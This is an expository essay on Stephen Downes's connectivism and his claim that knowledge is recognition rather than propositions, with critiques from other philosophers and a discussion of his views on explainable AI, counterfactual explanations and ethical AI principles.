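# Stephen Downes on explainable AI and the limits of propositional knowledge

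## What does Stephen Downes mean by connective knowledge?

Stephen Downes is a Canadian philosopher and education technologist, best known as a co-developer of connectivism, the thesis that knowledge consists of connections in a network and that learning is the growth or change of those connections. He calls this kind of knowledge "connective knowledge" and uses the idea to describe brains, societies and artificial intelligence. For related reasons, he has doubted that AI systems can explain their decisions or should have to. His argument is spread across more than 35 years of posts, talks and papers.

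Downes trained as a philosopher. He lists a BA (1986) and an MA (1987) from the University of Calgary, and doctoral study at the University of Alberta, completed except for the dissertation. *25 Years of OLDaily* (2026) recounts that he tutored by distance for Athabasca University, put a Manitoba community college on the web in the mid-1990s, and later joined the Canadian government's research organisation, the National Research Council (NRC). He retired from the NRC on 8 April 2026, so the affiliation on his older papers is out of date. In 2008 he and the education researcher George Siemens ran a course on connectivism that became known as the first massive open online course (MOOC). His newsletter, OLDaily, first went out on 15 May 2001 and had reached 6,584 issues by its 25th anniversary. Each item, as Downes explained to Panke in *If we want better AI, we have to become better people*,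 is a commentary of at most 200 words on something he has found online. In *Stephen's Retirement FAQ* (2026), he said the newsletter's survival would depend on donations. Donations fell well short, but he carried on, and in *My Ascilite 2026 Keynote* he was still commenting on other people's talks on 1 December 2026.

### Propositions, rules and neural networks

Connective knowledge is an alternative to propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is so. In the more familiar picture, knowing something means having a true proposition in mind. A proposition is what a declarative sentence states, and it can be true or false. "Paris is the capital of France" and its French translation are different sentences that state the same proposition. Downes rejects a strong version of this picture, which he describes in *Learning Networks and Connective Knowledge*. In that version, a person's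 belief about Paris matches a state of that person's brain one-to-one, as a kind of "brain writing".

Early AI researchers built programs on a similar model. In rule-based (or symbolic) AI, a programmer represents facts as strings of symbols and writes rules for manipulating them. A rule-based program for the English past tense might contain the rule "add -ed" and a list of exceptions such as "go" and "went". Anyone who wanted to know why the program produced "walked" could find the line of code responsible.

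A neural network has no such line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, it consists of many simple units, some of which take in the input, some of which give the output, with "hidden" units in between. Every connection has a weight, a number for its strength, and a negative weight inhibits the unit at the receiving end. If a_i is the activation of a sending unit and w_ij the weight of its connection to unit j, then unit j takes the value

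a_j = f(Σ w_ij · a_i)

where the sum runs over all the units that send to j, and f is a simple function that may, for instance, keep the unit at zero until the sum reaches a threshold. All the units compute roughly the same thing, so what a network can do depends mainly on its weights. In the most widely used training method, backpropagation, these start out random. The researcher presents an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Training typically takes hundreds of thousands of such adjustments.

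In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network to form the past tense of verbs. It learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds without being given the rule, and it coped fairly well with verbs it had not met. While learning, it made a mistake that children also make, producing forms like "broked". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that it did badly on some new regular verbs, which they took as a sign that networks match patterns without mastering general rules. Other researchers hold that the mind is a neural network and also, at a higher level of description, a symbol processor. So the fact that a brain is a neural network does not settle whether anything in it works like a rule or a sentence. Downes is on the radical side of this dispute.

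### The 2005 essay

Downes (2005) wrote *An Introduction to Connective Knowledge* in reaction to another article that treated new forms of knowledge as probabilistic. He writes that people grow up with two kinds of knowledge, of qualities (this apple is red) and of quantities (there are twenty schoolchildren in the yard), and he adds a third, knowledge of connections. Two things are connected, in his sense, when a property of one leads to or becomes a property of the other. A relation alone is not enough. For example, "Downes is taller than Fred" describes Downes by reference to Fred, without describing any interaction between them.

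He uses the same test against the probabilistic view. A pollster can count how Downes and a woman named Janet vote, and can estimate from many such counts how an election will go. But if Janet votes as she does because Downes told her to, the tally does not include that fact. Downes allows that a connected system will show statistical regularities, but argues that a regularity by itself does not imply a connection. This is close to the textbook distinction between correlation and causation, and it seems right. Connections can still be counted, though, and Downes accepts this in *Types of Knowledge and Connective Knowledge*, a lecture for the course with Siemens, where he says that people have to be able to see and count connections in order to talk about them.

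The lecture also distinguishes knowledge *of* networks from knowledge obtained *by* networks, which the essay conflates. A chemist who knows that carbon atoms link up one way in graphite and another way in diamond has knowledge of a network. The arrangement of atoms in the diamond also stores information about the intense heat and pressure that produced it, and in this sense Downes takes a network to be something like a sense organ. The Janet example illustrates only knowledge of a network, and "Janet voted that way because Downes told her to" is an ordinary proposition. Downes does not draw this conclusion, but if some connective knowledge cannot be expressed in propositions, it must be what networks store rather than what observers know about them.

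On this theory, what a pattern in a network represents depends on someone interpreting it. Downes's example is Richard Nixon on television. Viewers see a man, although the screen holds only pixels, and if asked, they would say the pixels belong together because a broadcast links them to the real Nixon. People also see swans in clouds and faces on Mars, where there are none, because they apply what they already know about connected things. Downes therefore describes emergence (the appearance of a whole with properties its parts lack) as "interpretation applied to connections".

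Downes says that a diamond's hardness does not reside in any single carbon atom, which is uncontroversial. He also says that the diamond would have no hardness at all without perceivers. This is harder to accept, since the diamond would presumably scratch glass with nobody watching. Sorting things into hard and soft does require a perceiver, and that weaker claim may be all the theory needs. One physical network can then support several descriptions, and the description people give depends partly on what they already know and what matters to them.

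Downes treats the meanings of words in the same way. In his example, which he admits is a vast oversimplification, the connections among small elements A, B and C make up the meaning of "Paris", and those among B, C and D make up the meaning of "plaster". The elements are subsymbolic, meaning that they lie below the level of symbols such as words. The meaning of "Paris" is distributed, in that it consists of many connections, each of which also contributes to other meanings. Knowing that snow is white is likewise a matter of being "organized in a certain way", so that the person says "white" when asked what colour snow is. Downes adds in a parenthesis, without arguing for it there, that nobody could tell whether a person knows this by examining their neural organisation.

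### Connectivism and the "black box" complaint

Downes (2012), in *Connectivism and Connective Knowledge*, defined connectivism as the thesis that knowledge is distributed across a network of connections, and that learning is therefore the ability to construct and traverse such networks. This definition could describe a student finding her way around the web. Downes (2022), in *Connectivism*, keeps that wording in the body of the paper but opens with a more exact definition, in which knowledge consists of the sets of connections between entities, where a change in one entity may result in a change in another. Learning is then defined as the growth, development, modification or strengthening of those connections.

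In the 2022 paper, Downes also attacks rival theories of learning. Some educationalists define learning as a change in a person's dispositions or capabilities, others as a change in what the person knows or as the acquisition of information. Downes calls these "black box theories" because they don't explain what happens inside the learner to make someone behave differently after a lesson. His own account is meant literally. When a person learns, a physical connection forms between two nodes in a network, or existing connections grow stronger or weaker. He thinks the proper "learning theories" are descriptions of the processes that do this. One is Hebbian learning, in which neurons that are active together tend to become linked. Another is backpropagation, though he doubts that human brains use it. In the 2005 essay, Downes himself had called a speaker's internal organisation the "black box"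 behind the disposition to say "Paris" on the right occasion, and the later paper tries to describe that organisation.

Downes wants a mechanism, and he faults other theorists for offering none. This is in some tension with his doubts about requiring explanations from AI systems, since engineers can inspect those systems' networks far more closely than any brain. The 2022 paper limits the mechanism to how connections change in general. Downes thinks we are unlikely ever to be able to say that a specific change in a network produces a specific piece of learning, because each person's experience differs from birth, and so each person's network differs too. Because this reason depends on variation between people, it applies less clearly to someone who studies a single network at length, or one of many identical copies of a network.

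Downes is also wary of how people describe what a network's parts do. Researchers say that an early layer of neurons in a vision network detects edges and that later layers combine the edges into features. Downes says that the neurons only receive input and send output, and that observers add the interpretation "detecting edges", as the television viewer adds Nixon. The interpretation may still be correct and useful, and he doesn't object to such language as long as nobody treats its connotations as part of the explanation.

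Downes and Siemens disagree about where a person's knowledge is located. By Downes's account, Siemens treats a person's neural network and the surrounding social network as one large network, so part of what a person knows is on Twitter or among friends. Downes treats the brain and society as separate networks that affect each other through perception and communication. On his view, what a person knows is entirely a matter of how that person's own neural network is organised. The 2022 paper does not spell out how this applies to AI, but it would place a system's knowledge in its weights and not in the documents it learned from.

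### One account for brains, societies and machines

Downes keeps the networks separate but applies the same theory to all of them. In the 2005 essay, he points out that no single person knows how to fly a passenger from England to Canada in a 747. Some people know how to make tires, others how to navigate or how to land, and the knowledge belongs to the society in which these abilities connect. He generalizes from cases like this, arguing that if a human mind can know, and a human mind is essentially a network, "then any network can come to 'know'".

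The inference is not valid as it stands, because a mind might be a network and owe its knowledge to something that other networks lack. Downes needs another premise, that minds know *because* they are networks. He supports it mainly by pointing to similarities between minds and other networks, including the claim that meaning arises in both brains and societies from connections among simpler things. He thinks some networks know poorly, as when panics and stock market bubbles spread through tightly linked societies. He proposes four conditions for a network to produce reliable knowledge: diversity of viewpoint, autonomy of the members, real interaction among them, and openness to new perspectives.

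Downes applies the same account to artificial networks. In the 2022 paper he observes that educators still compare the mind to a rule-following computer, even though almost all AI research has moved from rules to neural networks. In 2025, on LEARN's *ShiftED Podcast #69 From MOOCs to Mindsets*, he said that today's AI works by the strength of connections between units, and that he has been talking about networks of this sort his entire life. He also notes differences between human brains and artificial networks. For example, brains have thousands of types of neuron, while artificial networks have only a few.

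Downes wrote in *Connectionism* that connectionism, the attempt to explain mental abilities with neural networks, was "directly responsible" for much of his work. He encountered it as a doctoral student. In February 1990 he attended a conference in Vancouver whose participants included David Rumelhart, the philosopher Paul Churchland and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research. That summer he drafted a dissertation proposal, which he put online nearly two decades later. In *The Network Phenomenon*, Downes (2009) argued that connectionism vindicates empiricism, the philosophy that all knowledge originates in experience. Near the end, he suggested that an item of knowledge is a stable pattern of activation, one that tends not to change as the input varies, and that if so, we can no longer think of knowledge as sentences with propositional content.

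His committee rejected the proposal. According to Downes in *TNP* (2009), its members dismissed the idea that cognition could be non-propositional as ridiculous and recommended that he study mental content instead, though the proposal had denied that mental content exists. He wrote them a 30-page plan on mental content within a couple of weeks, but lost heart and gradually left academic philosophy for a cabin in northern Alberta, where he taught logic and worked on his computer.

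## Why does Downes think knowledge cannot be put fully into rules or propositions?

Downes never gave up the idea that his committee rejected, and in April 2017 he set it out in a very short post. Downes (2017) asks the reader to imagine seeing their mother walk through a train station. The reader can't help recognising her at once, without applying a rule, checking for essential features or inferring anything. Downes thinks all knowledge is recognition of this kind, and that a person knows something when they "can't not know" it.

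The rest of the post is about what causes this. Years of seeing her have made a pattern of connections grow in the reader's brain. When someone who looks like her appears, the pattern becomes active automatically and sets off other patterns associated with it. Put in order, the argument is:

1. To know something is to recognise it.
2. Recognition is involuntary, and it follows no rule, list of essential features or inference.
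3. This is because recognition is a property of neural networks, in which experience builds up patterns of connections.
4. These patterns are subsymbolic, so there are no rules or principles in them, and no models or representations either.
5. Knowledge therefore does not consist of rules or propositions.

Steps 1 to 4 are close to Downes's wording. Step 5 is partly a reconstruction, because the post does not mention propositions. But Downes had already denied, in *Knowledge as Recognition* (2014), that knowledge is a "propositional attitude", meaning a stance such as belief that a person takes towards a proposition.

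The fact that recognition is involuntary gives little support to the conclusion. A pocket calculator automatically shows 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, and it follows rules. A person's failure to notice a rule also doesn't prove that there isn't one, since most fluent speakers of English could not state its grammar. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 4 and the nature of the patterns.

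Downes allows that the person in the station might be mistaken, because an alien disguised as their mother might have turned up. He says their knowledge would not be at fault, since they would still know what their mother looks like. This helps to show that by knowledge he means familiarity with how she looks, which is neither true nor false. Nobody could know "that is my mother" in the alien case, because it is false. The person therefore cannot establish from recognition alone whether it is really her.

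Downes ends the 2017 post by cautioning that his account of neural networks explains how people know things, but doesn't justify what they know or provide evidence for it. In *Knowledge as Recognition*, written to fit a high-school philosophy assignment, he had called recognition "the knowledge and the justification for knowledge all rolled into one". The two statements are compatible if recognition needs no outside support and a description of neurons provides none. People still need to tell good recognition from bad. In his doctoral proposal, Downes suggested "relevant similarity" as the standard, in place of truth. For example, a generalisation from a biased sample fails because the sample differs too much from the population it is meant to represent.

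In the 2014 essay, Downes also argues that the propositional view of knowledge is "inherently self-contradictory." If knowledge consisted of propositions, he says, something prior to knowledge would have to lead people to believe them, yet knowledge is supposed to be the foundation of belief. His main example comes from David Hume, who observed that neither experience nor pure reason shows that one event must follow another. Small children and animals expect effects to follow causes anyway, out of habit. This is a good reason to think that some knowledge comes before language and inference, but it does not make the propositional view contradictory, since its defenders can say that people believe some propositions without deriving them from anything.

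Downes's argument depends on recognition covering more than faces. In *Knowledge and Recognition* (2012) he describes it as completing a partial pattern, as when someone sees half of a letter E and reads it as a whole E. To know that A is B is to react to A as though B were present, which is how the word "tiger" can bring a tiger to mind. The proposal treats inference the same way. A person who sees an alien that looks like a bird will expect it to fly, because the units active for "bird" activate the unit for "flight". Downes thought that people learn even formal logic from examples, such as "If I am in Edmonton then I am in Alberta". He cited experiments in which students taught only by example did about as well as students taught only rules, and students taught both ways did best. This result seems to favour stating rules, at least as a supplement to examples, but Downes found it inconclusive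 because college students are used to abstract reasoning and can treat the rules themselves as examples.

### A network of eight units

A small network shows how far the argument about patterns goes. The example is an illustration and not Downes's own. Eight units can each be + or − (that is, +1 or −1), and the network is to store two patterns:

A = (+ + + + − − − −)

B = (+ + − − + + − −)

The weight between units i and j is the product of their values in A plus the product of their values in B:

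w_ij = A_i · A_j + B_i · B_j

No unit has a connection to itself. Units 1 and 2 have the same sign in both patterns, so the weight between them is 1 + 1 = 2. Units 1 and 7 have opposite signs in both, so their weight is −1 − 1 = −2. Units 1 and 3 have the same sign in A and opposite signs in B, so their weight is 1 − 1 = 0.

If the network is now given A with unit 1 flipped to −, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total. Unit 1 receives 2 from unit 2 and (−2) × (−1) = 2 from each of units 7 and 8, which are both −. The total is 6, so unit 1 returns to +, and the other seven units stay as they were. The network has completed A from a damaged copy, much as a reader completes the half-printed E.

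Patterns A and B both contributed to every weight in this network, including the weights where their contributions cancelled out. The storage is distributed in the sense Downes intends, and nobody wrote a rule into it. Yet a rule describes the network fully: units 1 and 2 agree with each other and oppose 7 and 8, while units 3 and 4 agree with each other and oppose 5 and 6. Only four states satisfy the rule, namely A, B and the mirror image of each, and these are the only states in which the network settles. Anyone who knows the rule can also work out the weights, which are 2 for units that agree, −2 for units that oppose each other and 0 for all other pairs.

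So knowledge can be distributed and still be expressible. The argument that it is inexpressible also depends on scale and on a lack of features that people can name.

In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, the philosopher of science Donald Gillies (2024) illustrates the scale of real networks with the image-recognition program that won the 2012 ImageNet competition and started the deep learning boom. It had 650,000 artificial neurons and 60 million weights. Each neuron does simple arithmetic, but no one can follow so many at once. Still, size alone does not rule out a simple description. A balloon holds far more gas molecules than this network has neurons or weights, yet its temperature and pressure are enough to predict much of its behavior.

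A more important reason is the shortage of features that we can name. In one newsletter item, Downes quotes a writer who had learned at MIT in the 1970s that pattern recognition was applied logic: find the relevant traits, then classify by them. The writer found that this didn't work, partly because recognising the traits is at least as hard as recognising the category. Downes comments, "Exactly!" A daughter might say that she knows her mother by her smile, but picking out that smile is no easier than picking out her mother. In another item, Downes agrees with the computer scientist Daniel Lemire that classical AI failed because nobody could collect and interpret the billions of statements it needed.

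This is Downes's best reason, and the history of AI supports it, but that history shows only that programmers could not list the right features in advance. Someone who studies a network after training might still find and name features in it, though experiments would have to show whether this works. Downes's account of categories in the proposal also uses features with ordinary names. A robin is a typical bird because it has wings and a beak, lays eggs and flies, while a penguin has most of these features and is a less typical bird. No single feature is necessary, so a strict definition would fail, but a list of weighted features would describe the category quite well.

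### What "cannot be put into propositions" might mean

Downes tends to conflate at least three claims: that knowledge is not stored as sentences, that no sentence describes it exactly, and that no sentence describes it usefully.

Downes's reasons best support the claim that knowledge is not stored as sentences. In *TNP 5. Distributed Representation*, the fifth part of the 1990 proposal, Downes (2009) argues that an abstract rule can describe a process without governing it. For example, the rule about agreeing and opposing units is true of the eight-unit network, but no part of the network uses that rule. In the 2014 essay, Downes similarly asks whether language might be a way to express knowledge rather than knowledge itself.

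Downes sometimes goes further, as in a 2009 reply to the education researcher Tony Bates, where he wrote that the new kind of knowledge is not "sharp, definite, precise, expressible in language". If this means that no description could be exact, it is false of artificial networks. A list of all the weights and the formula that each unit applies describes such a network exactly, though the list for the 2012 image program would have 60 million entries. Downes had granted almost as much in the proposal, where he says that in any given system one can predict "with mathematical certainty" which input will activate which concept, and denies only that a general principle determines how much similarity is enough.

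A more modest claim is plausible, that many things people know have no exact *short* description in everyday words. Having a description also differs from having the knowledge. Memorising all 60 million weights would not enable someone to tell a cat from a dog at a glance. Downes seems to have something like this in mind when he says that teachers are teaching people "how to see". But a description can be complete without giving its reader the ability it describes.

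Sentences about the knowledge can still be useful. Downes writes in the proposal that there is "no doubt that abstractions are useful in description". How useful a description is depends on what someone wants it for. "She knew him by his walk" leaves out almost everything that happened in her brain, but a man in disguise could still learn from it what to change. People who ask for an explanation usually want a useful one and can do without a complete one.

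### Can any network know?

In an exchange with Downes, Jon Dron, a professor of computing at Athabasca University, disputed the claim that any suitable network can know. Downes had suggested that a social network might recognise genius in a person by responding to that person's behaviour in the way typical of recognition. In *More on Connectivism*, Dron (2014) replied that he did not believe systems recognise genius "in any meaningful way at all".

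Dron's main reason is that a society, unlike a brain, has no boundary. It is fairly clear what counts as a connection or a signal in a brain, but someone who studies a social network has to decide where it stops and whether to count messages, friendships, shared tags or facial expressions. Those decisions depend on what the researcher already thinks knowledge is, so the finding that the network "knows" something may be circular. Dron also argues that only a society's individual members could act as its output neurons. Each person receives different signals and so experiences a different network, which means there is no single network whose output an observer could identify. He accepts that societies learn, but only in a loose sense that also applies to thermostats.

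Downes had said that it is "a matter of empirical fact" whether neurons and humans form connections according to the same principles. In the 2012 post he had also made a more careful comparison. An aircraft's contrail and a ski trail have different causes, yet anyone can see that both consist of parallel lines and can draw conclusions from that. Likewise, knowing could be the same kind of thing in a brain and in a society without being identical in both. This is a fair reply to the complaint that people are not neurons, but it does not answer Dron's circularity objection, because somebody still has to choose which lines to look at.

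The objection has less force for AI. An artificial network has a definite list of units, weights, inputs and outputs, and Dron himself says that the relevant signals in a neural network are knowable in principle. His other complaint applies to AI more easily. He prefers to have several models at different levels, because descriptions of motivation, reflection or ritual in terms of networks "would lose impact and significance". If he is right, even a system that is entirely a network may have features that are easier to understand in other terms. That counts against concluding that only its connections can explain it because it is a network.

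### The case for a language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against step 4 long before Downes wrote it down. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they argued that thoughts have parts and a structure, as sentences do. Their central evidence is what they call systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think others related to it in meaning. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is expected if both thoughts are built from the same parts. But if each is a separate pattern of activation, a network could apparently have one without the other, and connectionists have to explain why this never happens in people.

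They added that a network can implement a symbol system, just as the circuits of an ordinary computer do, and quoted Rumelhart and McClelland as agreeing that this is possible. A theory of the mind should then describe the symbols, and the connections would be a matter of engineering. Step 4 could then be true of neurons but not of thoughts.

In the proposal, Downes replied to both men that grammatical rules, strictly applied, produce absurdities. "John loves pizza" becomes "Pizza is loved by John", and a rule that allows one clause inside another also allows sentences with too many nested clauses for anyone to follow. These examples are weak. Everyone understands the pizza sentence, odd as it is, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn would predict, and they could attribute the trouble with nested clauses to limits of memory. His argument from biology is better. Experimenters who stitched or injured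 the eyes of cats changed the pattern of connections in the animals' visual cortex, so experience shapes at least some of the brain's wiring. Downes inferred that the rules of thought may be learned too, in which case there is no reason to assume in advance that they resemble a language. He added that they could, and that researchers would have to look at brains to find out, but in the 2017 post he treats the matter as settled.

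According to *Connectionism and the language of thought*, some other connectionists declined the challenge on the grounds that the supposed regularities are spurious, while others, such as Paul Smolensky, built models meant to explain them without classical symbols. In one approach, a network codes a whole sentence as a pattern across many units and then transforms that pattern without first extracting the words. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) counted quite a number of such models and found it generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Neural networks now translate text and answer questions in ordinary language, but it is still disputed whether they do so by forming something like sentences inside. Their success therefore doesn't establish step 4, though it does show that a network can use a language well without anyone programming in the rules.

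### Knowing how

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher writing in the 1940s, distinguished knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is so. A witty person can make good jokes and spot bad ones without being able to give a recipe for either. Gillies recounts that when AI researchers in the 1970s asked experts for the rules behind their skills, many couldn't state them. He concludes that deep networks have knowledge-how, since they can recognise images, transcribe speech and play Go. Ryle's distinction supports Downes's view by offering a familiar way to say that someone can know something without being able to express it as a proposition.

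Ryle's version is more moderate than Downes's. In Ryle's version, people can extract rules from a skill afterwards to teach it, as cookery writers do, and knowing how usually comes with some knowing-that. In Gillies's example, a girl, Francesca, knows how to recognise her Uncle John, so she also knows that the man in the armchair is Uncle John. A defender of propositions could say the same about the mother in the train station.

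Gillies contrasts knowledge-how with "knowledge with a rationale", which he thinks deep networks mostly lack. People in the ancient world had seen day turn to night within every twenty-four hours and wrongly concluded that this happens everywhere, but it doesn't near the poles. Astronomy explains both the pattern and the exceptions, which no number of further observations in Greece or Rome could have done. Likewise, a judge has to support a verdict with reasons that an appeal court can examine, and Gillies thinks a network trained on past hiring decisions should not choose between job applicants, because it could repeat old biases without anyone noticing. He allows two exceptions to the general lack of a rationale in networks: methods for explaining them have had some success, and people can learn something about a network from its training data.

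"Knowing how" may also be too generous a term for what a network has. In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Thalmann (2026) concludes that a network plausibly has a thin kind of know-how, meaning that it performs well within the domain of its training. Thalmann denies that it has tacit knowledge in the fuller sense of the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who had in mind a person with a body who means something by what they do. Nor does a network's knowledge become tacit because nobody can see how the network works. A lock's forgotten combination is also hidden, but it could still be put into words. This counts against Downes, who in 2009 borrowed Polanyi's terms and called network knowledge "tacit and ineffable".

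Downes would probably not accept that knowledge with a rationale is a separate kind of knowledge. In *Knowledge as Recognition* he says that reasoning is itself a form of recognition, such as recognising the common forms of an argument. He may be right about what happens in a judge's head, but the written judgment still consists of propositions, and an appeal court can check them against the evidence and the law without knowing anything about the judge's brain.

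## What does Downes say about demands that AI be explainable?

Since about 2018, Downes has commented on the demand, now found in many policy documents, that AI systems give reasons. His comments are usually newsletter items of a few sentences about someone else's article. Several of the early items are undated, and he doesn't mention his theory of knowledge in them.

One of them describes the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as new, so it probably dates from around 2018, when the regulation took effect. In it, Downes answered the complaint that nobody can look inside the "black box" that makes the decisions. He agreed that an AI system has too many input variables for people to understand it through simple rules. But he wrote that they can know a lot about it, including its data sources, algorithms and deployment. They can also understand the range of its possible outcomes,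 which gives them "a portrait of how a given AI operates".

Most of this is transparency, meaning openness about a system's data, design, testing and use. A system can be transparent in this sense even if no one can explain each of its decisions. For example, a university could run thousands of old student records through a program that flags students at risk of dropping out, and learn that it flags part-time students unusually often. But a student it flagged would still not know why.

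Downes was less hopeful in two other undated items. In one, he wrote that explanations of AI decisions in education "will either be very difficult to get or not very useful", and promised to explain why in detail later. In the other, he recommended an article on health care whose authors thought that the consensus for explainable algorithms overstated the benefits and undercounted the drawbacks. He said the same argument applies to education, but he didn't defend the comparison. Doctors can often check a diagnosis against later tests, but nobody can check an essay's mark that way, so reasons arguably matter more in education.

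Downes also thinks "explainable" is the wrong word and much prefers "interpretability". He says that explaining means answering a why-question. Interpreting includes this but is broader, and means finding the meaning of various aspects of the system. A complete interpretation must therefore be at least as hard to get as an explanation, but a partial one may be easier. For example, someone could establish what a risk score measures and which inputs it uses without being able to say why a certain student scored 80.

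### Counterfactual explanations

If explanations are hard to get, a counterfactual might do instead. This is a statement of what would have had to be different for the system to give another result. Suppose a lender scores each applicant by taking her yearly income in thousands of dollars and subtracting 10 for every missed payment, and lends to anyone who scores at least 40. (The example is an illustration and not Downes's own.) An applicant who earns $45,000 and has missed one payment scores 35, so the lender refuses her. Two counterfactuals are true of her case:

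- If she had earned $50,000, she would have scored 40 and got the loan.
- If she had not missed the payment, she would have scored 45 and got the loan.

She can use either statement without knowing the formula. A lender with a large neural network could produce such statements too, because the method needs only the network's inputs and outputs. If f is the network, x the applicant's data and y′ the result she wanted, the lender looks for the altered data x′ that

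minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures the size of a change. Somebody has to choose d. Nothing in the network determines whether an extra $5,000 of income is a bigger change than one missed payment, and a different choice can give the applicant different advice.

Downes called the paper he was commenting on potentially very useful, but asked how anyone knows that a counterfactual is true. A counterfactual about the system is easy to check by entering an income of $50,000 and running it again, but what would have happened to the applicant is harder to establish. To earn $5,000 more, she might have had to change jobs, and a more realistic lender might hold a new job against her. Philosophers commonly say that a counterfactual is true if the result holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the change has happened, but people can disagree about which worlds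 those are.

In 2025 Downes described counterfactuals as the best candidate for explainability he had seen, but he called their semantics "notoriously murky" because someone must at least define the context and the range of alternatives in advance. This is a problem for a lender giving advice, but it matters less to someone contesting a decision. If changing only the applicant's sex from female to male turns a refusal into a loan, the system's decision depends on sex, whatever would have happened in other possible worlds. The test is less good at showing that a decision doesn't depend on sex, because the system might ignore the entry for sex but infer it from a first name.

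### The 2021 lecture

Downes (2021) began *Explainable AI*, a lecture given on 15 December, with a demand from a House of Lords committee. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take".

Downes then listed four senses of "explanation", citing a survey by Miller. An explanation may assign causal responsibility for an event, or it may answer a why-question, which presupposes some alternatives. It may also be an inference to the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence, or a justification that lets an observer understand the reason for a decision. An explanation in one sense may not be an explanation in another. For example, a low mark in mathematics may have caused a program to reject an applicant to a music course, but it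 does not justify the rejection if the course involves no mathematics. The committee did not specify which sense it meant.

Most of the slides survey other people's methods and don't present Downes's own argument. Some of the methods produce models that people can read directly. In one example, a program learned a rule for when Roger Federer would beat Andy Murray at the 2013 Australian Open: he had to win more than 59% of rallies of four to nine shots, win more than 78% of points when serving at 30-30 or deuce, and aim fewer than 20% of his serves at the body. Other methods explain one decision afterwards without changing the original model. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour around a single case. Another slide, citing a Google white paper, says that machine learning has moved further from explainability as it has evolved, while the public's idea of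 explainability has stayed the same.

In the last part of the lecture, Downes turned to research on how people explain things to each other. In one account, the explainer first works out what caused an event and then conveys this to someone, trying to close a gap in that person's knowledge. According to the final slide, what counts as an explanation depends more on who is asking and who is explaining than on anything inherent in the system. The slide links to a Brookings Institution article, so the idea may not be original to Downes.

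If the thought is right, the Lords committee's demand is incomplete, because it doesn't specify who has to find the explanation satisfactory. An engineer looking for a fault and a rejected applicant need different explanations. This arguably makes explanation easier, since no single answer has to satisfy everyone.

### "On ethical AI principles"

Downes's longest statement on demands that AI be explainable is part of a blog post of 29 May 2025, which he adapted into a journal article, *On ethical AI principles*, in 2026. In the post, he took nine principles for ethical AI from Google's search AI, including fairness, accountability and "transparency and explainability", and criticised them one by one (Downes, 2025). In the article, he concluded that no set of principles represents a consensus on the ethics of AI in education. When it came out, he gave three reasons: the principles are too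 vague to apply, not everybody supports them, and organisations that do support them will drop them in particular circumstances.

One proposal Downes criticizes is the "unified framework" of five principles, including "explicability", that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls proposed in 2019. In a comment on a blog post about it, *MIT - unified framework of five principles in AI society* (2026), Downes wrote that the framework breaks down because some people reject some of the principles, and because disputes arise as soon as anyone defines them more precisely.

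Downes complains that transparency and explainability are two very different principles merged into one. He also doubts, for several reasons, that people could use what the merged principle promises them. It is hard to require that users understand AI, he says, when much of the population can't comprehend basic facts of science, geography and history. Anyone could understand how AI works in principle, because it involves only basic maths, but checking the calculations at human speed would take several lifetimes. Disclosing the training data would not help much either, because people can't comprehend billions of bits of information and would call the data "fair" or "representative" by intuition.

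The objection about lifetimes of arithmetic is weaker than it looks, because few people who ask for an explanation want to check the arithmetic. The point about training data is stronger, but it applies only to a reader working alone without tools. A statistician can work out how many faces in a set of photographs are dark-skinned without looking at every photograph.

Downes also says that the demand amounts to saying that "AI systems should be designed differently than they are". That is true, but most safety rules also require design changes. Carmakers, for example, had to redesign cars to fit seat belts. His point is an objection only if an explainable design is impossible or costs too much, and he doesn't try to show that here.

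Downes thinks people really want a story about beliefs, motives and intentions, like the ones they tell about one another. But AI ethicists object to describing machines in those terms, which leaves everyone "in a bit of a quandary". After discussing counterfactuals, he ends with the claim that matters most for his thesis, which is that being able to see or explain what an AI does arguably has nothing to do with the morality of the AI or its use. Most people can't explain internal combustion, but this has little bearing on what they say about the ethics of driving, and they don't need to know how a sausage is made to decide whether they enjoy it.

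The engine example shows that someone can judge a technology without knowing its mechanism, but not that knowledge of the mechanism is never morally relevant. People changed their minds about leaded petrol when they learned what came out of the exhaust. The example also leaves out uses of AI such as deciding who gets a loan, where applicants need grounds to appeal.

Downes more or less accepts that a government could have good reason to require explainability even if it isn't an ethical principle. In his view, ethics is a personal matter of what someone is willing to allow of themselves, while rules for other people belong to law and politics. He writes that he has nothing against politics "except when it pretends to be ethics". In October 2026, Downes (2026) repeated that there is no consensus on ethical codes, but said there is an independent need for social and political institutions to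 govern technologies like AI. In the 2025 post, he resists the pronouncement that "there must be an explanation" when it is made as though it were a moral truth that binds everyone.

### Does the case rest on the theory of knowledge?

Downes does not rely on his theory of knowledge in the 2025 passage. He mentions neither connective knowledge nor recognition without rules, and someone who believed that all knowledge consists of propositions could accept every step of his argument. His remark that AI is nothing more than basic maths fits poorly with his older description of network knowledge as ineffable. He comes closest to the theory when he says that a computer completely ignores the meaning people see in a body of data, which recalls his view that observers supply the interpretation.

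In March 2026, Downes replied to Michael Feldstein, who had complained that the mathematicians and engineers in AI labs are not trained to judge explanations by falsifiable theory. Downes asked what would happen if "we don't get neat theories and predictions", and whether understanding has to mean telling a causal story. He only asked the questions, but a reconstruction of his view is that, if understanding doesn't require a causal story, people might understand an AI system in the way they know a familiar face, by long acquaintance with what it does.

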